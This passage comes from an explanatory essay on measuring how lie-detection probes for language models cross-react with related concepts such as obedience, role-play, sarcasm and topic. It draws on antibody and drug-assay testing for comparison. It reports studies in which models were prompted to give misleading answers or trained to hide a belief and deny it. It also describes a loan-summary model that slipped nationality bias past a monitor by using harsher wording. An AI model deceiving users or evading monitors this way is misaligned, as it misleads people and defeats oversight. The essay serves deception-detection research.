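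For each of 97 questions, Berger wrote an honest answer, a lie, and a misleading answer that wasn't false. Three small models then chose among them. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times, and Mistral-7B only 22 times, which is fewer than random guessing would give.

Next, Berger trained truth probes on these models, using either bare statements or statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that the probes classified as deceptive.

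| Model and training data | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral, statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma, statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes trained on bare statements missed around half of the misleading answers. Probes trained on dialogue missed fewer in all three models and also produced fewer false positives. Berger suggests that the dialogue-trained probes may have learned something about deceptiveness as well as falsity, because a false statement is more clearly misleading when it answers a question.

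These probes may be responding to a poor fit between question and answer rather than to deception, though. Some of the misleading answers barely address the question. For example, one answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats says that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. If the probes respond to poor fit, they would also flag an honest person who had misunderstood the question. They didn't learn this directly from the training data, because Berger had a language model write each question to suit its statement, whether the statement was true or false. But Berger didn't test honest answers that were irrelevant, so the results can't rule out this explanation.

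### Obedience mistaken for honesty

The Boeing example suggested that some probes may respond to whether the model is doing what it was told. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on eight earlier probes, including several by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

In the first test, which used role-play, Llama-3.3-70B answered factual questions as a normal assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes ranked the assistant's true answers as more honest than the characters' false ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the model gave the true and false answers under different instructions, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the instructions alone.

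Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both the true and the false answer after the same instruction to play the character. The AUROC of the standard Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of Cooney and colleagues' probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A true answer was now out of character, and the probes tended to score it as the dishonest one.

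In another test, the researchers set truth against obedience in simple arithmetic. In one question, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The two answers were "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but correctly formatted. Other questions required round brackets, so a preference for one type of bracket couldn't explain the results. All but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. The exception reached 0.96, but it had ranked true and false answers the wrong way round in the first role-play test, so this result is not a reason to trust it.

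If the effects of truth and obedience on the score add up, an AUROC below 0.5 means obeying the format usually raised the honesty score more than answering correctly did. In this test, the probes' cross-reactivity with obedience was therefore above 100%.

The training data can explain this. One of the earlier truth probes was trained on dialogues in which the user asks the model to state a fact and the model gives a true or false reply. A false reply also disobeys the user, so truth and obedience coincide in every example. When von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the true answer broke an instruction, their new probe scored 1.0 on the bracket test and 0.976 on the shared role-play test.

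One further test separated truth from how likely the model was to give an answer, and another separated it from the private beliefs of the character the model was playing. Each of the earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests on Llama. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney and colleagues' probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the shared role-play test. Something else about the role-play answers must have caused its low score, but von Klinski and colleagues don't know what.

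### Is deception one target or several?

Gupta and colleagues count a false line spoken by an actor as honest, because nobody is trying to fool anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer from a pretend flat-earther as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant and exposes the user to the same misinformation. Both choices are reasonable, but a probe that flags every falsehood spoken in character would be wrong by the first definition and right by the second. Whether the response is an error depends on what the person using the probe wants to detect, as it does when an opiate screen reacts to codeine.

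Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether role-play counts as strategic deception, and they see a similar problem with reflexes. A stick insect misleads predators just by its appearance. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may have learned only that whining works. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. They want a detector for AI behaviour like the poker player's, but it can be hard to tell from the behaviour which of the three it resembles.

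In one example, a model trained to summarise loan applications was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have acquired a habit of using harsher words. A researcher who doesn't know which is true can't label the example as deceptive or honest, and so can't say whether a probe should fire.

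Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is varied and that organisations should build probes for the particular kinds they worry about. Work by Cooney and colleagues offers some support. They trained models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. The Goldowsky-Dill type of probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies but only 0.52 on these denials, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It was also close to guessing when they produced the same kind of denial with instructions instead of training, so the type of lie seems to matter.

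Different kinds of deception have something in common. Natarajan and colleagues found that the scores of their probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were strongly correlated, and that many probes could detect evasion, hoaxes and forgery. They acknowledge that the specialised probes may partly be detecting a shared signal of deceptive intent.

Uneven results across test sets are also weaker evidence than they seem that a model represents different kinds of lie differently. A probe that responds mainly to obedience will do well on sets where the lies break the model's instructions and badly on sets where the instructions call for lying, even if the model represents every lie in the same way. This could explain the standard probe's 0.374 on lies under pressure. To show a difference in representation, researchers would have to compare the two kinds of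 lie with obedience held constant.

Most plausibly, different kinds of deception share a signal, but current probes mix it with other things and don't capture it well enough to detect every kind. Whether or not such a signal exists, a builder can't calculate a cross-reactivity for "deception" without deciding what counts as the target. If the target is false statements, a flat-earther's answer is a correct detection and Bronston's reply is a correct negative. If the target is attempts to mislead, Bronston's reply is a miss and the actor's line is a false positive.

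## Which related concepts should a probe be tested against?

Once a builder has decided what counts as deception, they need to choose which related concepts to test the probe against, because there are too many to test them all. Assay makers also can't test every compound a patient might take, so researchers have tried to predict from chemical structure which ones most need testing.

### Ranking molecules by similarity

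The 0-to-1 score that Krasowski and colleagues used for steroids and drug screens is called Tanimoto similarity. It is calculated from a list of 166 structural features by dividing the number that both molecules have by the number that at least one of them has.

Suppose molecules A and B each have 40 features and share 30. Together they have 40 + 40 − 30 = 50 different features, so their similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. Molecule C is a fragment of A with 20 features, all of which A also has, yet its similarity to A is only 20/40, or 0.5.

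Krasowski and colleagues illustrate the score with PCP. One of PCP's metabolites scores 0.784 against it, the cough medicine dextromethorphan 0.565, and the painkiller meperidine 0.538. All three trigger at least some PCP tests. Ketamine affects the brain in much the same way as PCP but scores only 0.333, and it isn't known to trigger any PCP test. A pharmacologist listing drugs that act like PCP would have put ketamine near the top and probably left out dextromethorphan.

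The score is most useful when there are too many candidates to test. Designer drugs are a good example, because underground chemists keep making new variants of existing drugs. Krasowski and Ekins (2014), in *Using cheminformatics to predict cross reactivity of "designer drugs"*, compared similarity scores with published cross-reactivity results for several assays. One assay targets JWH-018, a synthetic cannabinoid. Of 95 compounds tested on it, 30 had a cross-reactivity of at least 1%. Similarity predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.859. (A caption in the paper gives 0.987, but that is the value for a different assay.)

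| Similarity cutoff | Cross-reactants above it | Other compounds above it | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.673 | 27 of 30 | 21 of 65 | 48 |
| 0.623 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 65 | 60 |
| None | 30 of 30 | 65 of 65 | 95 |

With the lower cutoff, a chemist could have skipped 35 tests without missing a cross-reactant. But that cutoff is obvious only in hindsight, and a chemist with a new assay would have to guess it.

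Similarity predicted reactions even better for MDPV, a stimulant sold as "bath salts". A cutoff of 0.63 separated the five compounds that reacted, including MDPV itself, from the 30 that didn't.

It also missed some cross-reactants by a wide margin. 3-(1-naphthoyl)-1H-indole scores just 0.455 against a JWH-018 metabolite but triggers three assays for synthetic cannabinoids. It has the same overall shape as the JWH drugs but lacks their long tail, so it resembles molecule C in the example above. The missing tail lowers its score, but the antibodies can evidently bind without the tail.

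### Where to find candidates for a probe

A probe builder can start with a taxonomy that groups the target concept with its siblings. For deception, these include other ways of saying something false, such as honest mistakes, jokes and fiction, and other ways of withholding information, such as openly refusing to answer. They correspond to the 16 relatives of morphine that Immunalysis tested. But a taxonomy reflects how people classify concepts, and a model may represent them differently. Some siblings will not cause false positives, as with ketamine.

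The training data can reveal candidates that no taxonomy would include. The builder lists the other ways the positive and negative examples differ, such as length, tone or whether the speaker follows instructions, and counts how often each attribute agrees with the label. The more often an attribute agrees, the more the probe may have learned to rely on it. This check only covers attributes the builder thinks of, although a language model could label the examples for hundreds of attributes.

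Cosines can help find concepts that nobody thought to test. A builder with a library of concept directions for the model can calculate the cosine between each direction and the probe's weights, then test the concepts with the highest values. For 10,000 concepts and 4,096 activations, this takes about 41 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Unlike Tanimoto similarity, which compares a molecule with the assay's target and ignores the antibody, the cosine is calculated from the probe itself. The probe's weights include whatever it learned from its training examples, so a high cosine can expose a bad training set as well as overlapping concepts.

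But the library's directions also come from examples and may have the same flaws, as may the "sink" and "toilet" probes. The cosine also doesn't measure how far each concept moves the activations, so a concept with a modest cosine could still raise the score a lot if it moves them far.

Real traffic shows which harmless topics are common enough to matter. Suppose a probe flags 2% of coding requests and 90% of sarcastic remarks. If coding makes up 30% of traffic and sarcasm 0.1%, wrongly flagged coding requests will make up 0.6% of all traffic, and wrongly flagged sarcastic remarks only 0.09%. A panel of closely related concepts would include sarcasm and probably miss coding.

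A builder would need to update a probe's test panel when the model gets new users or new uses, because different concepts may become common in its inputs. Changes in drug use affect immunoassays in a similar way. Some assays for tricyclic antidepressants cross-react with cyclobenzaprine, a muscle relaxant. According to Krasowski and colleagues, by 2007 American doctors prescribed cyclobenzaprine more often than any tricyclic. A laboratory could therefore get more false positives from the same antibody because patients were taking different drugs.

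Past false alarms are the most direct evidence of which related concepts to test. *Immunalysis tapentadol assay reformulation resolves tramadol interference* describes a laboratory that noticed a rise in false positives on its test for tapentadol, an opioid painkiller. The package insert listed a cross-reactivity of 0.3% for a related drug, tramadol, at 60,000 ng/mL. The laboratory found 28 false positives in samples that contained tramadol, and 61% of these had less than 60,000 ng/mL of the drug. Either the insert was wrong or something else in the samples was also cross-reacting. So even a substance already on the panel may need retesting if users complain.

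Researchers can also share their false alarms. *Referencing cross-reactivity of detection antibodies for protein array experiments* tested a detection system for chicken antibodies on 7,390 human proteins and found that it bound 61 of them. Anyone who uses the same system can check their results against those 61. Researchers could just as easily publish a list of texts that wrongly trigger a probe, but it would only include false alarms that somebody had investigated.

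### An example panel for a deception probe

Suppose the target is an attempt to make the user believe something the model believes is false. A first panel might look like this.

| Related concept | Example | Source | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The model gives a wrong date it believes is right | Taxonomy | It is false, like most lies, but the model isn't trying to mislead |
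| Fiction | A story about a dragon | Taxonomy | It contains false sentences that nobody is meant to believe |
| Open refusal | The model says it won't reveal a password | Taxonomy | It withholds information, as concealment does, but openly |
| Disobedience | A correct answer in the wrong format | Training data | Lies in the training examples may also break instructions |
| Surprising truth | Bananas are berries, botanically speaking | Training data | Lies are often less likely outputs than the truth |
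| Honest discussion of deception | An explanation of how phishing works | Training data | The probe may have learned the topic |
| Computer code | A program that sorts a list | Traffic | It is very common, and one lie probe responded to it |
| Sarcasm | Praising the weather during a storm | Past false alarms | Two deception probes flagged nearly all of it |
| Reciting a lie | An actor rehearses a swindler's lines | Past false alarms | The same two probes flagged this too |
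| Nearest other concept | Depends on the model and probe | Cosine | It may be something nobody thought of |

The panel depends on the probe's target. If the probe were meant to detect every statement that the model believes to be false, the panel would include misleading but true replies like Mr Bronston's instead of the actor's lines.

Each row also covers many kinds of text, so a single example is a poor test of it. Within fiction, a probe might respond to a fictional confession but not to a fairy tale, much as one tricyclic assay responded more strongly to a metabolite of quetiapine than to quetiapine itself.

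### Close concepts that may not interfere

Some concepts on a good panel will probably have little effect. In *POOLBENCH* (2026), Agarwal trained probes for 17 concepts on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly to compare ways of merging the activations of all the tokens in a text. Agarwal also checked whether the probes relied on neighbouring concepts. For pairs such as planning and conditionality (the use of "if" and similar words), Agarwal masked the words most strongly tied to the neighbour and remeasured the probe's AUROC.

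Masking one concept's words hardly changed most other probes' AUROCs. The main exceptions were among causation, contrast and conditionality, where masking the words for one more often shifted the AUROC for another by over 2%. Agarwal expected some overlap among these three and treats it as a genuine shared signal.

This is only weak evidence that the probes were specific. Masking "if" doesn't necessarily remove conditionality from a passage, because the rest of the sentence may still imply it. An AUROC can also stay the same while the probe keeps flagging a small group of texts, as the scam probe did with the newsletter. Several of the probes also didn't work. Those for causation, hedging and contrast had average AUROCs of around 0.4, which is worse than guessing, so a stable AUROC is little evidence of what they detect.

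Agarwal also steered the models towards each concept and divided the increase in a neighbouring concept by the increase in the target concept. Only four concepts responded strongly enough for this ratio to be informative, and their ratios were generally close to or below 1. Agarwal considers this reasonably specific, but at a ratio of 1 the neighbour increases as much as the target.

### Cross-reactants that don't look related

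The main objection to any such panel is that the worst cross-reactant may have no obvious connection with the target. The best evidence comes from antibody drugs, which can harm a patient by binding to the wrong protein. Some developers therefore test their antibodies against thousands of human proteins, whether or not they resemble the target.

*The emergence of cell-based protein arrays to test for polyspecific off-target binding* (Norden, Navia and colleagues, 2024) describes a screen that tests antibodies against about 6,000 membrane proteins. The paper reports that 33% of leading antibody drug candidates bound at least one unintended protein, as did about 20% of antibodies in clinical development or on the market. The researchers work for Integral Molecular, which sells the screen. The company's article *1 in 3 Antibody Drug Candidates Bind Off-Targets* gives the first figure as 83 of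 254 candidates and adds that the unintended proteins were almost always unrelated to the target.

In one example, an antibody against GLUT4, a protein that carries sugar into cells, also bound a signalling protein called Notch1. The two proteins share less than 7% of their sequence, but both contain the short pattern of amino acids that the antibody binds.

"Almost always" probably overstates how often this happens with a new antibody. Integral Molecular acknowledges that developers had already tested most of these candidates against the target's own protein family. They would have dropped or redesigned many that bound a relative, so most of the remaining off-targets would be unrelated proteins.

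In *Off-target reactivity in clinical monoclonal antibodies*, Dai, Brouillard and colleagues (2026) tested 174 approved or clinical-stage antibodies against 6,172 human proteins and found that 28% bound at least one unintended protein. They checked nine of these interactions with a different method and confirmed all nine.

The examples include unintended binding to both related and unrelated proteins. Tralokinumab, which targets the immune signalling protein IL-13, also binds the related protein IL-4. Tanezumab targets a nerve growth factor and also binds TSLP, an unrelated protein involved in asthma. Overall similarity can mislead even among related proteins. Ociperlimab's target and the unintended protein it binds share only about 26% of their sequence, but they match at six of the 15 positions where the antibody touches its target.

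These studies show that testing against related proteins isn't enough, though they don't establish that unrelated proteins are the bigger problem. The same is probably true of probes. For example, a lie probe responded to computer code, which few people would have listed beforehand as related to lying.

### Adding a broad random screen

A probe builder can start with a small set of unrelated texts to catch probes that respond to almost anything. Antibody developers similarly use panels of unrelated targets to reject antibodies that bind indiscriminately, according to *Computational counterselection identifies nonspecific therapeutic biologic candidates*. Dai and colleagues ran a quick test for this kind of binding. Of the 19 antibodies with high scores, 14 bound at least one unintended protein in the full screen, compared with 34 of the 155 with lower scores. A high score is a useful warning,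 but most of the antibodies with unintended targets passed the quick test.

The full equivalent for a probe is to score a large random sample of text and have people read whatever scores highest. The sample has to be large to include rare topics. If a topic appears in one text in 10,000, the chance that a sample of n texts includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 texts. Even then, the sample may contain only one or two examples, and the probe might not respond to those.

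Protein screens avoid this problem by testing each protein separately, however rare it is in the body. A probe builder could do the same by drawing 6,000 topics at random from an encyclopaedia and asking a language model to write 20 short texts about each. The resulting 120,000 texts would cover rare topics as heavily as common ones. The random sample of real traffic is still necessary, because generated texts may lack whatever triggers the probe in real ones.

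Broad screens can also miss real targets. Dai and colleagues first tried theirs on 28 antibodies whose intended targets were all in the collection, and it detected the target for only 21. Three of the seven failures involved the same protein, CD20, which crosses the cell membrane several times and may not have folded properly in the screen. A probe builder should therefore mix some known examples of deception into the random texts, written in the same style, and check that the probe flags them. If it doesn't, a lack of false alarms on the other texts is little evidence that the probe is specific.

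## How is a probe's response to a related concept measured?

Once a builder has a panel of related concepts, they need to measure how strongly the probe responds to each one. AUROC can't tell them, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves in a few lines. As in the two-concept model, T and N are 1 or 0 depending on whether a text contains the target and the related concept. Take any number α between 0 and 1 and compare two scores:

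s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN

Under s₂, every text with the target scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α, which is less than 1. So s₁ and s₂ both rank every text with the target above every text without it, which gives both an AUROC of 1. But adding the related concept to a text raises s₂ by α and leaves s₁ unchanged. The cross-reactivity of s₂ is α, so a probe with a perfect AUROC could have a cross-reactivity of 0%, 50% or 99%.

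Researchers who build scores from text seldom rule out that the scores reflect other attributes of the text. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 influential papers that proposed ways to measure abstract social concepts. Eleven gave partial evidence that their scores were distinct from attributes such as topic and style, and the other six gave none.

### Four measures

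Klein calculates four figures for each probe:

- Decodability is the AUROC for the target on new texts, with the two concepts as strongly correlated as in the training texts.
- Leakage is how well the score predicts the related concept when the target is held fixed. Klein calculates the AUROC for N among texts with the target, and again among texts without it, and averages the two distances from 0.5.
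- Conflict is the AUROC for the target on texts that contain exactly one of the two concepts.
- Counterfactual sensitivity is the average change in score when an edit changes only the related concept, divided by the gap between the average scores of texts with and without the target.

Counterfactual sensitivity is cross-reactivity with a different divisor: the gap, instead of the effect of editing the target. On restaurant reviews, where Klein could compare the two divisors, editing the target moved the most accurate probes' scores by 84% to 119% of the gap, so the choice of divisor makes only a modest difference. The figures below are Klein's counterfactual sensitivities, written as percentages and called cross-reactivity.

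Some noise-free scores show how the measures differ. Suppose the two concepts agree in 90% of texts.

| Score | Decodability | Leakage | Conflict | Cross-reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| T + 0.1N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| T + 0.8N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 80% |
| −N | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Undefined |

Only the last column distinguishes a slight response to the related concept from a strong one. Leakage jumps to its maximum as soon as there is any response, and conflict stays perfect until cross-reactivity reaches 100%. Klein also warns that −N, which ignores the target, gets a perfect conflict score. Real scores contain noise, so leakage and conflict change more gradually. They also have the advantage of requiring only labels, not edited texts.

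Measures based on labels can also wrongly suggest that a probe responds to a related concept. Li and colleagues built a score for gratitude in online comments and found that word-use features, which they treat as a stand-in for topic, explained 78% of its variation, while length and style explained only 2%. They take the 78% as a warning that the score may be tracking topic. But people mostly express gratitude with words like "thanks", so a good gratitude score would also be easy to predict from word use. Testing whether topic itself affects the score requires changing the topic while keeping the gratitude the same.

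### Editing one concept at a time

Klein's restaurant reviews come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a collection made for this kind of test. Crowdworkers rewrote real reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five other workers then labelled the opinions in each version. If a probe is meant to detect the reviewer's opinion of the service, its score shouldn't change when the lobster goes from "excellent" to "terrible".

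For three other pairs of concepts, Klein had a language model write the edits. One probe distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies, and the edits changed the person's gender by swapping pronouns, gendered nouns and the first name. Two more probes detected negative opinions in Amazon product reviews. Some edits added or removed a negation, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Others added or removed the first person, for example changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

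Two language models then judged each pair of texts, which they received in random order without being told which was the original or what was supposed to change. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the target was the same, the related concept had changed, nothing else important had changed, and the text still read as fluently. For the product reviews, Klein used a word list to check the change in the related concept, and both judges also had to agree that the opinion was just as strong. One of the judges, gpt-oss-120b, also wrote the edits, so the other judge is the more independent check.

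Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and should change neither concept. These edits serve as a control, like the plain solvent that a technician adds to the comparison sample in an interference test. The typical placebo edit moved the score by 1% to 6% of the gap between the target classes, so rewording alone could cause a shift of that size in a single text.

Klein tested 70 ordinary probes for each pair of concepts on each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes came from ten methods, including subtracting averages and logistic regression, each applied at seven layers. Each probe was trained on 2,000 texts, and in the main experiment the two concepts agreed in 90% of them. That rate is realistic for the biographies, since 85% of the surgeons in the original data are men and 91% of the nurses are women. It is an artificial stress test for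 first-person writing, which is about equally common in negative and positive reviews.

### Equal accuracy, unequal cross-reactivity

The table below arranges some of Klein's results like a package insert. The fifth column covers every probe whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, meaning that the 90% confidence interval for the difference stayed within 0.01. The last two columns show results for a single logistic probe, with the layer and settings that gave the highest AUROC on a separate set of texts.

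| Target | Related concept | Model | Best AUROC | Cross-reactivity of equivalent probes | Logistic probe | Logistic probe, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | Qwen | 0.966 | 54–83% | 83% | 13% |
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | Gemma | 0.979 | 25–63% | 63% | 0% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 9–42% | 22% | 0% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | Gemma | 0.998 | 11–33% | 24% | −1% |
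| Negative opinion | Negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 3–12% | 4% | −3% |
| Negative opinion | Negation | Gemma | 0.994 | 2–11% | 3% | −1% |
| Negative opinion | First person | Qwen | 0.993 | 11–22% | 17% | 0% |
| Negative opinion | First person | Gemma | 0.994 | 6–25% | 10% | 0% |

In the worst of the equivalent restaurant probes, changing only what the reviewer says about the food moves the "service" score 83% of the way from one class to the other. The biography results show the limits of AUROC more clearly. On Qwen, 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent to the best, and a builder who looked only at AUROC would have had no reason to prefer the probe with 9% cross-reactivity to the one with 42%.

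Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't reliably help either. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and cross-reactivity ranged from −0.61 for restaurant reviews to +0.38 for biographies, both on Gemma. A negative correlation means that more accurate probes tended to be less cross-reactive.

A low average can also hide large effects on individual texts. When Klein trained restaurant probes on Qwen with balanced examples, the median probe's score shifted towards the food opinion by only 7% on average. Ignoring direction, the average shift was 25%, because the edits raised some scores and lowered others. Placebo edits moved the score by about 6%, although they were smaller than the crowdworkers' rewrites. An insert should report both averages, because a user with a fixed threshold cares about each text whose score crosses it.

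### Where the cross-reactivity came from

The two-concept model gave two sources of cross-reactivity: correlated training examples and overlapping directions. Klein's results contain both.

The product reviews give the clearest evidence about correlated examples, because Klein tested two related concepts on the same kind of text. Negation is naturally more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), while the first person is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). When each concept agreed with the target in 90% of the training texts, the median cross-reactivity was 12% to 17% for the first person and 5% to 6% for negation. The probes learned to use the first person from the way Klein selected the training texts, not from how people write reviews.

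Balanced training removed most of the average effect. For biographies and product reviews, cross-reactivity was between −8% and 8% for all the near-best probes. For restaurant reviews on Qwen, it still ranged from 2% to 28%.

The restaurant reviews were probably harder because the directions for service and food overlap, with a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83. The two-concept model predicts a cross-reactivity of about that size for a probe made by subtracting averages over balanced examples. Klein used the measured directions to predict the cross-reactivity of such probes and was off by 11 percentage points on average. Logistic probes had much lower cross-reactivity, 13% on Qwen and zero on Gemma, as the two-concept model predicts for a fitted probe when there is little noise.

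Klein also tested the same recipes on artificial 256-dimensional activations, built like the two-concept model. Edits to these activations can be exact because the experimenter adds or subtracts the related direction itself. When the two directions were at right angles, cross-reactivity rose from about zero with balanced training to about 75% when the concepts agreed in 90% of examples. With balanced training, increasing the overlap between the directions raised cross-reactivity by 83 to 87 percentage points, while the AUROC of the ordinary probes changed by at most 0.03. Klein made the noise strong in this test, so the overlap affected even the logistic probes.

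### Choosing a less cross-reactive probe

A builder who has trained many probes can use the measures that take less work to choose among them. Klein compared the usual choice, the probe with the highest AUROC on development texts, with the probe that had the highest conflict score on the same texts. Choosing by conflict score requires labels for the related concept but no edits.

Klein then added 35 "erased" probes to the candidates. For each one, Klein calculated the average difference in activations between texts with and without the related concept, separately for each target class. Klein then removed those directions from the activations and fit a logistic probe to what remained. The table shows the probes' cross-reactivity on Qwen and Gemma, averaged over three training samples in which the target and related concepts agreed in 90% of texts.

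| Target and related concept | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict score | Highest conflict score, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 69% / 41% | 54% / 26% | 34% / 11% |
| Occupation and gender | 22% / 24% | 13% / 14% | 3% / 2% |
| Negative opinion and negation | 4% / 4% | 4% / 3% | 0% / 0% |
| Negative opinion and first person | 17% / 10% | 11% / 8% | 7% / 4% |

The improvement reduced accuracy only slightly. Choosing by conflict lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.012 among ordinary probes, and by at most 0.007 with the erased probes included. Choosing by leakage was less reliable. Among probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC, the one with the least leakage had higher cross-reactivity with negation than the default choice (7% versus 4% on Qwen).

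Erasure reduced cross-reactivity but did not always eliminate it. For the logistic probes on Qwen, cross-reactivity fell from 22% to 7% for gender and from 83% to 34% for food. One likely reason some remained is that Klein estimated the directions from the training sample. With 2,000 texts and 90% agreement, each target class has only about 100 texts in which the two concepts disagree, so the estimate is rough.

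Klein examined one related concept at a time, so it isn't clear whether a probe chosen for its low response to gender responds more strongly to something else, as Roche's new cortisol antibody did. A builder who selects a probe this way should therefore retest it on the whole panel.

### There are no pure standards for concepts

All of these percentages depend on the edits. A chemist can test an assay with a steroid bought from a chemical supplier, as Krasowski and colleagues did. Sarcasm has to be written into a text, and a writer who adds it will usually change the text's tone, length and vocabulary too.

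Chemical standards aren't perfectly pure either, and an impurity can also bind the antibody. *Broad Cross-Reactivity of a Microcystin ELISA Confirmed Using 19 Quantitative Reference Materials* warns that earlier figures for these algal toxins may be unreliable because many of the available standards were poor. But the researchers could measure the traces of other microcystins in their own materials and correct for them. The largest correction lowered microcystin-RY's cross-reactivity, calculated per molecule, from 164% to 154%. There is no comparable way to measure how much tone a text edit has accidentally added. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) offers a partial substitute, with methods to gauge how wrong an estimate could be if the analysis leaves out some of the other language in a text.

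Klein's two judges accepted only 86 of the 210 food edits (41%), but they were very strict. They accepted only 44% of the placebo edits, which just replaced neutral words in restaurant reviews with synonyms. The judges' reports of major unintended changes are stronger evidence that the food edits were impure. One judge reported such changes in 32% of the food edits and the other in 22%, while neither reported any in the placebo edits.

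Impure edits inflated the measured cross-reactivity of the near-best restaurant probes on Qwen. It was 61% to 115% when measured on all 210 edits, and 46% to 89% on the 86 accepted ones. Without the filter, some probes would have seemed to respond more strongly to food than to service. The filter hardly changed the figures in the other three settings. The probes ranked similarly with and without it in every setting, so comparisons between probes are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

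Klein checked the judges against crowdworkers' labels on 529 pairs of restaurant reviews. The labels supported 94% of the edits that both judges accepted, compared with 83% of all the edits. But the judges also rejected half of the edits that the labels supported. If those rejected edits differ systematically from the accepted ones, the filter introduces its own bias.

Klein also planted errors in edits that the judges had accepted. Both judges passed 6% to 8% of the product reviews in which the opinion had been reversed, and none of the biographies in which the occupation had changed. They missed smaller shifts more often, passing 16% to 18% of the reviews in which the opinion had become clearly stronger or weaker. They passed most of the edits that changed a minor fact, which the rules allow.

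A change in the strength of an opinion can look like cross-reactivity. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also makes the review more negative, which is what the probe is supposed to detect. Klein found that, with balanced training, the negation edits moved scores in this direction by about 6% to 7%, mainly when they removed a negation. Klein attributes the shift to sharper opinions, not to reliance on negation. Two other language models each rated 12% to 22% of the same 50 accepted negation edits as wrong. An edit counted as wrong if it changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or broke the text.

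Some concepts may not be separable from related ones. Klein tried a fifth setting, in which probes detected toxic comments and the edits replaced mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people with mentions of Christians or straight people. Both judges accepted only 13% of these edits, mostly because the swap changed what the comment claimed. For example, a comment about a baker who discriminates against a gay couple makes a different accusation if the couple is straight. The accepted edits gave a cross-reactivity of 24% to 45% for near-best probes on Qwen, but these edits come from the small share of comments in which the group's identity mattered least.

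### Making cleaner pairs

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They noticed that a language model asked to change one attribute of a text tends to tidy up the rest. One remedy is to edit each text twice. In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured how much an initial vowel affected the reward. The true effect should be about zero.

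One such review had a reward of −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant also corrected the typos, and its reward was −5.6. Comparing the two would make it seem that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had the model rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. This version had no typos either, and its reward was also −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the whole experiment, the estimate from single rewrites became more biased as they added typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

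The method works if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. Correcting typos meets the first condition. Klein's negation edits probably don't, because removing a negation tends to sharpen an opinion and adding one tends to soften it, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary". After two rewrites, the version with the negation would still be milder, so the error would remain.

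Another remedy is to write both texts from scratch. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that human edits only approximate the text that would have existed if one concept had been different. They instead specify a recipe for each text, which consists of a set of concepts, rules for how these affect one another, and background such as a template and an invented author. A language model turns the recipe into a text such as a CV. To make the matching text, they change one concept, keep the background fixed, and run the recipe again with no randomness in the model's choice of words.

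Text pairs that a language model writes from a recipe are perhaps the closest thing to a reference material for concepts, since anyone with the recipe and the model can make more. But Toker and colleagues call their pairs "silver" because the texts are synthetic. Their recipes also let a change in one concept alter others that depend on it, whereas a cross-reactivity test has to hold those fixed. And the language model might write about a woman in a warmer tone than about a man even if the recipe doesn't mention tone.

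### Testing several doses

Klein's edits switch a concept on or off, which is like testing an assay at a single concentration. Cross-reactivity in immunoassays can change with concentration, so chemists prefer to test several. Hazenoot and colleagues similarly varied the amount of on-topic text when testing their probes for environmental, social and governance topics. They built ten-sentence paragraphs in which k sentences were about the topic, with 30 paragraphs for each k from 0 to 10, and checked whether the probe's score rose with k.

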